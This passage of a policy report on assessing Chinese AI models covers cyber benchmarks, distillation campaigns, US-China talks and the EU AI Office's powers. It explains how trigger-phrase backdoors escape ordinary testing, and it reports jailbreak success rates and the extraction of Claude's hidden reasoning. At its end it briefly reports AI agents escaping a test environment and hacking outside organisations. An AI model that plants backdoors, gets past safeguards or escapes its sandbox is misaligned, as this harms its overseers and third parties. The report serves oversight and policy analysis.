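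On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two bodies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. Ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed, since one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The mock network also has no defenders, and the attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Still, the one success shows that the model can complete the attack, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

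Just Security praises the speed of the joint work but complains that American testing of Chinese models is otherwise slow and sporadic. It also criticises the UK institute for publishing only on American systems until 2026. The complaint about speed is partly fair, because companies start building on a popular model within days. But the week spent on the joint work allowed only a narrow assessment. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. There were no results on biology, hijacking or political bias. A quick preliminary report followed by a full one would serve users better than either alone.

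The centre did not publish findings on agreement with CCP positions for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 either. Representative Khanna has questioned this omission. The centre's public work therefore does not show whether Chinese models have become more or less censored since Kimi K2 Thinking.

### GLM-5.3 and rival accounts of its abilities

According to NIST, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released its weights about two weeks later. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted that time for security checks and stronger safeguards, and that it planned to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. The US centre published its assessment on 17 September. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

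Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic go further than the centre's ranking. They regard GLM-5.3 as similar to Claude Mythos Preview at building complete exploits unaided. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so this would put the lag at the short end of the British range. They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an obvious interest in showing that its own models are safer.

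Other evidence suggests a wider gap. Barry places GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of six to seven months earlier, when Mythos Preview did not exist. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once each, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models.

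Z.ai's own figures also put GLM-5.3 well behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Mythos 5 gained more from the four extra hours, which is consistent with the British finding that Chinese models fall further behind on longer work.

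Z.ai's score of 54.4% is not directly comparable with government scores. Z.ai explains in the notes to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that it combined three runs and counted a stage as reached if any run reached it. A 30% chance of reaching a stage in one run becomes about 66% over three independent runs, so readers who compare Z.ai's score with a single-run average from the US centre will underestimate the gap.

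### Cost per task

CAISI found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one in 2025, but found V4 Pro mostly cheaper in 2026. These findings depend heavily on the comparison model. For V4 Pro, CAISI looked for an American model that was neither much weaker on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. Counting only tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

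The spread is wide because the two developers charge differently for different kinds of token. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 for input its system had recently processed and $3.48 for output. OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.4 mini were $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. Take an invented task in which an agent reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads two million old ones as it works and writes 50,000:

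V4 Pro: $0.174 + $0.029 + $0.174 ≈ $0.38

GPT-5.4 mini: $0.075 + $0.150 + $0.225 = $0.45

V4 Pro is cheaper here because rereading costs little. If the model instead reads 100,000 new tokens once and writes a 10,000-token answer, V4 Pro costs $0.21 and GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.12.

The UK institute compared the Chinese models with large American ones of similar cyber ability and found much bigger savings. At list prices, a full run on a mock network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. Both governments give every model the same token allowance, which is a fair way to compare skill but may understate the threat from cheap models, at least on tasks where they sometimes succeed and another attempt is worth making.

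### Effort, settings and hosted versions

CAISI took several precautions when it tested GLM-5.2, which matter because a government that wants its own country's models to win might be suspected of not trying hard enough with foreign ones. It used the settings Z.ai recommends and checked its installation by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. For mathematics, it also used a special prompt from Z.ai, a few lines of instructions about how to lay out an answer. Without that prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

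The same model can get different scores from the same testers. The centre gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment published six days later, without explaining the change. The difference is small compared with the American models' lead, but it would matter when comparing two Chinese models with similar scores.

The UK institute says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because it did not adapt its methods to get their best performance. To check whether more computing would change the result, it also ran tests with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, and 96 tasks instead of 70. It still matched each open model with the same closed ones.

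Further training may add even more ability. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and scores on exploit tests more than doubled. Z.ai attributes all the gains to later training. Few outsiders could repeat that work, but anyone with the weights and enough hardware can train the model further. A score at release is therefore a minimum, and the model's ability may rise above it for years.

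For the capability tests, the centre used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the surrounding filters switched off, which required the developers' cooperation. With the filters on, the American models would have refused some of the questions, and the Chinese models' lag would have looked smaller than it is.

For the safeguard tests, the centre switched the filters back on. It tested GLM-5.2 without filters because people who download the model don't get any. The comparison is a fair measure of what a malicious user could obtain, but not of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

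The centre tested a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on rented servers rather than through Z.ai's online service, so its assessment does not show whether Z.ai's website is safe to use. Many people use Chinese models through the developer's website or a reseller, and the company running the service may add filters, change the model without notice or keep what users type. The centre warns that results could differ on such services, especially for security.

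### Why testing cannot rule out backdoors

The centre's duties include looking for backdoors in foreign models, but its GLM-5.2 assessment covers only capabilities, hijacking and safeguards. Ordinary testing is poorly suited to the search. A developer could train a model to behave well except when it meets a particular phrase, and then, for example, write code with a hidden flaw. If the phrase is ten tokens long and the model knows 100,000 different tokens, the number of possible phrases is

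100,000^10 = 10^50

A tester who had tried a billion phrases every second since the universe began would have covered about one in 10^23 of the possibilities. The model would pass every benchmark, because none would contain the phrase.

Testers who have a model's weights can search them for suspicious patterns, but nobody can yet determine from the weights everything the model would do. The trigger for a hidden behavior could also be a topic or a date instead of a fixed phrase.

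Even when testers find a harmful pattern, they may not be able to tell whether someone planted it. Just Security reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned subjects the CCP considers sensitive. This could be sabotage, but it could equally be an accident of training, because a model that has learned to treat some subjects as unwelcome might do worse work whenever they come up.

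CrowdStrike could find the effect because it had an idea which subjects to test. Suppose a model normally writes flawed code 20% of the time and a sensitive subject raises this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a tester needs about 290 programs with the subject and 290 without it. That is practical for Tibet or Taiwan, but not for every subject a developer might have chosen.

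Testers can measure whether a suspected backdoor trigger works, but nobody can verify that a model has no backdoors. Just Security lists the presence of backdoors among the things that testers can measure and write into a standard, but it would be unwise to let a model into a power station's control system because a standard certified it as free of them. Limiting what the model can access and having its code independently reviewed protect against backdoors that no tester has found.

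## What governments know about Chinese AI beyond released models

A government cannot learn from a released Chinese model whether its developer has a stronger unreleased one, where the company got its chips, whether the Chinese armed forces use the model, or what the company plans to build next. It has to learn these things from spies, export records, American companies, Chinese publications and conversations with Chinese officials.

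### What a downloaded model leaves out

Take training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making a model. A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations at

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Anyone with the files can work out *N*, but *D* has to come from the developer. For DeepSeek V3, *N* is 37 billion, and DeepSeek reported that *D* was 14.8 trillion, which gives

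6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

If DeepSeek had trained the same design on twice as much text, the files would be the same size but the training would have taken twice the compute. The formula also leaves out failed runs and the smaller experiments that come before a large training run.

Testers also can't learn much about a developer's safety practices from a released model. If the model refuses to discuss nerve agents, its developer probably trained it to refuse. But testers can't tell whether the developer asked a chemist how much the model could help someone make them, or whether it would have cancelled the release if the chemist had found a serious risk. The model's files don't show military use either, because an army can download the same copy as everyone else.

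### Intelligence and chip records

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit insiders and break into networks. They keep most of their findings secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much the agencies know about Chinese laboratories or how often they are right.

Analysts can use export control records to estimate how much computing power a company has. Licence applications name buyers, and smuggling cases reveal routes and quantities. These estimates are less reliable when companies rent chips abroad, because those chips would not appear in counts of Chinese imports. The former State Department official who wrote for Just Security cites Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying that Moonshot obtained advanced chips both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand.

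Chip supply can also explain a developer's timetable. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, DeepSeek released V4 late because it first tried and failed to train the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, though it uses Huawei's to run the finished model. If that is right, Chinese chips were good enough to serve customers but not yet to train a leading model. Benchmarks of V4 could not have shown this. Some reporting of this kind is thinly sourced. Lawfare's explanation that V4 handles only text because DeepSeek was short of computing power and cash comes from a Chinese technology blogger.

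### Chinese papers and patents

Chinese researchers publish a great deal, including on military subjects. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a review of more than 80 papers and patents by Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. In one paper, researchers from a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing said they wanted AI help with sensitive source code but could not put an American model on their networks. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it inside the military network.

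The paper is good evidence of what the unit tried, but it appeared in 2025 and used a model from 2022. Some of the other papers are weak evidence of dependence on American AI. For example, researchers at the army's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone using distillation, a technique engineers everywhere use on their own models. Published papers also omit whatever the Chinese authorities want to keep secret, and a paper about a prototype does not show that any unit uses it.

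### What American companies can see

American developers can observe how Chinese users use their services, and sometimes learn about a Chinese model before its release. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that the company caught the Chinese developer MiniMax collecting answers from Claude for a model MiniMax had not yet released. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

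A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a similar episode involving Z.ai. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers built hacking challenges and had a leading model from another American company solve them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anyone who knew this before the release could have predicted that GLM-5.3 would be unusually good at hacking, as the US centre later found.

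Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. One customer, whom Anthropic judges likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, had uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether a particular person was behaving abnormally.

This forwarding could also mislead government testers. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Anthropic in one ten-day period, and a tester using Kimi through Moonshot's own service might have been measuring Claude if their requests were forwarded. Kimi K3 scored far below the best American models in the joint US and British test of a hosted copy, so the answers probably came from Kimi itself. Testers can avoid the problem altogether by running downloaded weights.

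Company reports have limits as a source. Anthropic sees only what passes through its own service, it competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports the export controls that would hold them back. Governments and the public also depend on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

### The distillation advisory of 8 September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness.

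Distillation is legal, and developers routinely use it to train small models on the output of their own large ones. The accusation concerns how the Chinese companies got the output. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' answers to build competitors. According to the agencies, the companies therefore bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked.

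A model's reasoning is its most valuable output for training a student model, which learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning and returns a coded reference to it, which lets Claude resume that reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic reports that Moonshot saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. DeepSeek used the same method.

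Anthropic published its figures for five of the companies it caught:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

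The daily averages assume that Alibaba and Moonshot were active for all three months. The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because the periods differ so much. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. The counts also cover more than training data. Some exchanges were customers' requests that a Chinese company had forwarded, and Z.ai used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

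Anthropic traced the earlier campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence seems convincing, but nobody outside the company can inspect the logs. The advisory is only partly independent, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied on them.

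The advisory also contains dates that cannot be right as written. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but these include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. R1 had been public since January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the advisory does not make this clear. Their list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which Moonshot could have downloaded without covert access.

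| Claim | Who makes it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Six companies extracted billions of tokens | US agencies | Anthropic's totals, but not the logs behind them |
| The Chinese government was likely aware | US agencies | Policy documents that encourage distillation in general |
| Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5's output | Kratsios and US agencies | Release dates |
| Distillation is the core of the companies' strategy | US agencies | Papers that describe the practice, but not how much it contributed |
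| Kimi K3 came from Moonshot's own innovations | Moonshot | Whatever methods the company publishes |

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. In the official documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not tell companies to use American models.

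### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The most specific accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Kratsios claimed on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build it (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The September advisory repeats the claim and calls the Fable 5 data "significant" but gives no amount.

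Moonshot denied the US claims of IP theft. Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked on X that the company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reports that AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted.

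Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first release. Anthropic opened it to the public on 9 June and switched it off on 12 June because of the US export controls, so Moonshot had about 18 days of access in total. That is still far too short for Fable's output to have shaped the main part of Kimi K3's training, which takes months, but long enough to collect examples for the final stage of training. In a 2024 paper that Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 examples for further training of an Alibaba model.

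Anthropic's September report gives the claim little support. It says that Moonshot's traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus models and that only one distillation case involved Fable. The attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic did not publish. For now, the public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is fairly strong, but the evidence that Fable 5 contributed much to Kimi K3 is weak.

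In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a statement translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the distillation accusations baseless. The spokesperson also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but did not name any. The comparison does not address the main complaint, which concerns the use of thousands of fake accounts. American companies do not need fake accounts to use open-weight Chinese models because they can download them.

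### How much of the narrowing gap distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' work. That doesn't follow, because a company may collect an enormous amount of data and gain little from it. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used for V3, but even a small share can matter, because a few well-chosen examples late in training can change a model's abilities a good deal. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the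 Chinese companies collected.

Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the American answers, which only the Chinese developers could do for their own models. Outsiders may get a rougher estimate by watching what happens as American companies add defences. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning before returning it, and with Fable 5.1 it stopped new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract the full reasoning. If Chinese progress slows noticeably as such defences spread, while chip supply stays about the same, the American official was probably right.

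If distillation is the main reason the American lead has shrunk, tighter account checks would do much to restore it. If Chinese engineers are mostly responsible, the checks would change little, and officials who relied on the checks would have a false sense of security. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong warn that too much distillation could also harm China by stifling original work and leaving developers waiting for someone else's breakthrough.

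### The $5.6 million misreading

In January 2025 many investors and commentators concluded that DeepSeek had built a model close to the American frontier for less than $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, partly because buyers seemed to need far fewer chips than expected.

The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it based R1. DeepSeek had counted 2.788 million hours of chip time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

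2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

The number is plausible for the final training of V3. Spreading the 3.3 × 10^24 operations over that many hours gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the chip's rated speed for standard 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek stated in its report that the number covers only this final training and excludes earlier research and experiments. The number also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. People had compared the price of this one training run with the entire budgets of American laboratories.

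The three agencies call the figure misleading for another reason: it omits the true cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation. But such data is cheap to buy. At $15 per million tokens, a common price for a strong model's output at the time, a billion tokens cost $15,000. Distillation would have saved DeepSeek the much larger cost of producing reasoning of that quality itself, which the agencies do not estimate.

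Reading a public document carefully would have prevented most of the mistake. A government with a few people who had trained large models could have explained it to ministers the same afternoon.

### The US centre's part in assessing Chinese AI

The US centre is supposed to supply that expertise, since its duties include assessing foreign AI and working with the intelligence agencies. If the agencies learn that a Chinese company has rented a certain cluster or hired a certain team, the centre's researchers can work out what kind of model that would allow. They can also advise the agencies on what to look for. An analyst who has never trained a model may not realise that a change in how a company collects reasoning data matters more than its next product launch.

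IFP doubts that the centre can do much of this on a small budget. The "limited" version it costed would mostly do basic research, and only the fully funded version could work closely with the agencies on foreign AI projects. IFP adds that briefings for policymakers are already infrequent and tend to be "high-level and sanitized" because there are too few experts to give them. The Just Security article estimates that a robust operation, including regular tests of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year, four times what the centre had in fiscal 2026.

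The centre can easily neglect this work because nobody outside government notices if it fails to assess Huawei's chip output, whereas a new model comes out on a known date and people ask for test results. The public cannot see how much of this work the centre does for other agencies.

### Chinese evaluation bodies

China has no single counterpart to the UK institute. In February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents the country in international discussions. Its members do the technical work. They include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry that writes standards and runs safety benchmarks.

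Some published Chinese safety testing resembles British and American work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported tests of Chinese and American models for hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, but the laboratory could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. Foreign testers can repeat such tests on the open-weight models to check the results. The laboratory also builds its own models, which gives it a conflict of interest that neither the US centre nor the UK institute has.

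The Chinese government has legal power over developers that the American and British testers lack. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to go through security assessments and register their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessments focus on political content, and the regulator does not publish detailed results. Chinese officials may therefore know a lot about models that foreign governments have not seen, though not necessarily about how well those models can hack.

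### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Contact between the American and Chinese governments over AI grew in 2026, mostly as part of trade talks. In July, American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, according to Reuters' sources. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment. China's Commerce Ministry said that in September the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

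At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that month, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" and says the next meeting will be held "by November", while China's State Council says "in November".

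Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants a channel through which the United States and China can quickly alert each other if one of their own models is involved in a serious incident. But the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026). They would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. The channel might cover events like the British testing accident of July 2026, in which AI agents attacked real people and organisations. If a similar accident in a Chinese laboratory had reached an American company, the company could easily have mistaken it for a deliberate attack by the Chinese state.

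### The case for and against engagement

People who favour more contact can point out that foreign governments know least about Chinese developers' safety practices, which they can't learn about by downloading a model. A conversation with a Chinese tester might reveal whether a company checks for biological risks before it publishes weights, which can't be recalled afterwards. Chinese developers sometimes respond to such concerns, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to work on security. Shared test methods would also make it harder for either government to dismiss the other's results as propaganda.

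Opponents reply that Washington could not verify what it heard. The Chinese testers depend on the state, and a company that secretly sends its customers' requests to Claude is unlikely to be candid about its unreleased models. Sharing a good test would also help Chinese developers train their models to pass it, and a test of hacking or weapons skills may contain dangerous information. Because the dialogue began in trade talks, China might ask for something in return, such as better access to chips. The Just Security article instead proposes making Chinese AI development harder through stronger export controls, closer cooperation among American developers and sanctions on companies that distil their models.

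These objections count against relying on Chinese statements about capabilities, but much less against an incident channel. A warning that an agent is loose on the internet is useful even from a rival, because the recipient can check its own networks within minutes. The sender also has a reason to be truthful if the other side might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. Joint work on tests calls for more caution, so it could begin with open-weight models and harmless tasks. This would reveal little and show whether testers in the two countries get the same score from the same model.

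## The EU AI Office and its legal power to demand access

The US centre and the UK institute see unreleased models only because developers let them. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand access to a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The 2024 EU AI Act grants these powers. By early December 2026 the office had used them to ask companies questions but had not announced a compulsory test of any model.

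### Powers under the AI Act

The Act applies to "providers", the companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must keep technical documentation for the authorities. If a model has "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm, its provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

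These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission could not enforce any of them until 2 August 2026, when it gained all four of these powers:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The documents were not enough, or the model may pose a systemic risk |
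| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The company acted intentionally or negligently |

Before an evaluation, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate a developer's compliance only if the developer's documents have left questions open. A developer that answers everything fully can therefore avoid a compliance evaluation, but not an investigation of systemic risk, which the office can start without asking for documents first.

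The EU's access rules go well beyond what the American and British testers have by agreement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company does not see the test questions. Each decision must specify the technical means and the deadline, and it can set a minimum speed, since a slow connection could ruin a test that needs thousands of runs.

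The Commission can appoint outside experts to test on its behalf, choosing them from a standing list, through a tender or directly from its scientific panel. It must take into account any contract an expert has had with an AI developer in the past 12 months, and the developer being tested can object to the choice. This rule is sensible, but many of the best independent evaluators earn part of their income from developers. The regulation does not automatically exclude them.

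Refusing access is an offence in itself, and so is giving a misleading answer, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with €100 million could be fined 15% of its turnover.

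In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the powers over general-purpose models. Under the amended law, the office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group, and can inspect premises to do so. The law obliges the Commission to give the office adequate staff, money and equipment, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

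The powers are weakest before a model's release, when testing is most useful. The Act generally exempts testing that a developer does before launch, according to a *New York Times* article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A developer that knows it is building a systemic-risk model must tell the Commission, so officials should at least learn that the model exists. In an emergency, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. But it needs evidence of both a breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage, and either may be hard to find in a model it has never tested.

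### The code of practice

The office deals with developers mostly through a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code turns the Act's general duties into specific ones in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can use it to show they comply with the law. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to prove it meets them.

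By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Meta had publicly refused, and xAI had accepted only the safety and security chapter. The first list of signatories contained no Chinese developer.

Signatories with systemic-risk models send the office three main kinds of document. The first is a safety framework, which explains how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The second is a report on each new model's risks, tests and safeguards, due by the time the model goes on the market. The third is a report on any serious incident, with a first version due within two days if the model helped to disrupt critical infrastructure and within five if it was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, signatories should also bring in independent evaluators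 for most new systemic-risk models.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a single commitment, under which a company must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks the others' work. A company can meet much of this requirement with an organisation chart. But the commitment also requires it to give those people enough staff, money and computing power. An official who asks for these figures may learn how seriously the company takes safety, which testing a model would not reveal.

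### Staff, pay and outside help

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in a parliamentary answer that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit therefore had at least 20 or so technical staff, compared with more than 100 at the UK institute.

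Press counts of the safety unit's staff vary. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36 on 28 July. Three days later, the Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). If all 38 had joined the safety unit, it would have roughly doubled in size, but the *New York Times* still put it at about 40 people in late September. The AP story may have described the existing unit as a new team.

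Recruitment has been slow for several reasons, some of which the Commission could fix. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's job advertisements in autumn 2025. EU staff pay little tax, but the UK institute's top technical salary is about $189,000. Applications took months to process, and some candidates found other jobs while they waited. The Commission hired its first technology specialists as contract agents, who, unlike EU officials, do not have permanent posts.

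The Commission's staff must also be EU citizens, which rules out most British and American researchers. Informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities further limits whom the office can hire. At least two people left the office for the UK institute in 2025, though Friederike Grosse-Holz, an early recruit to the safety unit, had come from that institute.

The safety unit had no head for its first year and a half, until the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has 20 years' experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. By August 2026 Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, held the job, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).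 The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can formally alert it to a systemic risk.

The office will probably rely heavily on contractors for hands-on testing. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluations, divided among subjects such as cyber attacks and loss of control. That sum is useful but small compared with the UK institute's £66 million a year. The office also needs someone who can tell whether a contractor's evaluation is thorough.

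Estimates of the staff the office needs are much higher than its current headcount. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units. Both figures cover more than testing, because the office also has to write guidance, handle complaints and prepare cases that could go to court.

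### The first requests for information

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU.

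Virkkunen said the safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that she did not name any recipients but said some leading developers had received no request because they were already in close contact with the office. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine only after that.

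The most serious test so far concerns two incidents from the summer. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

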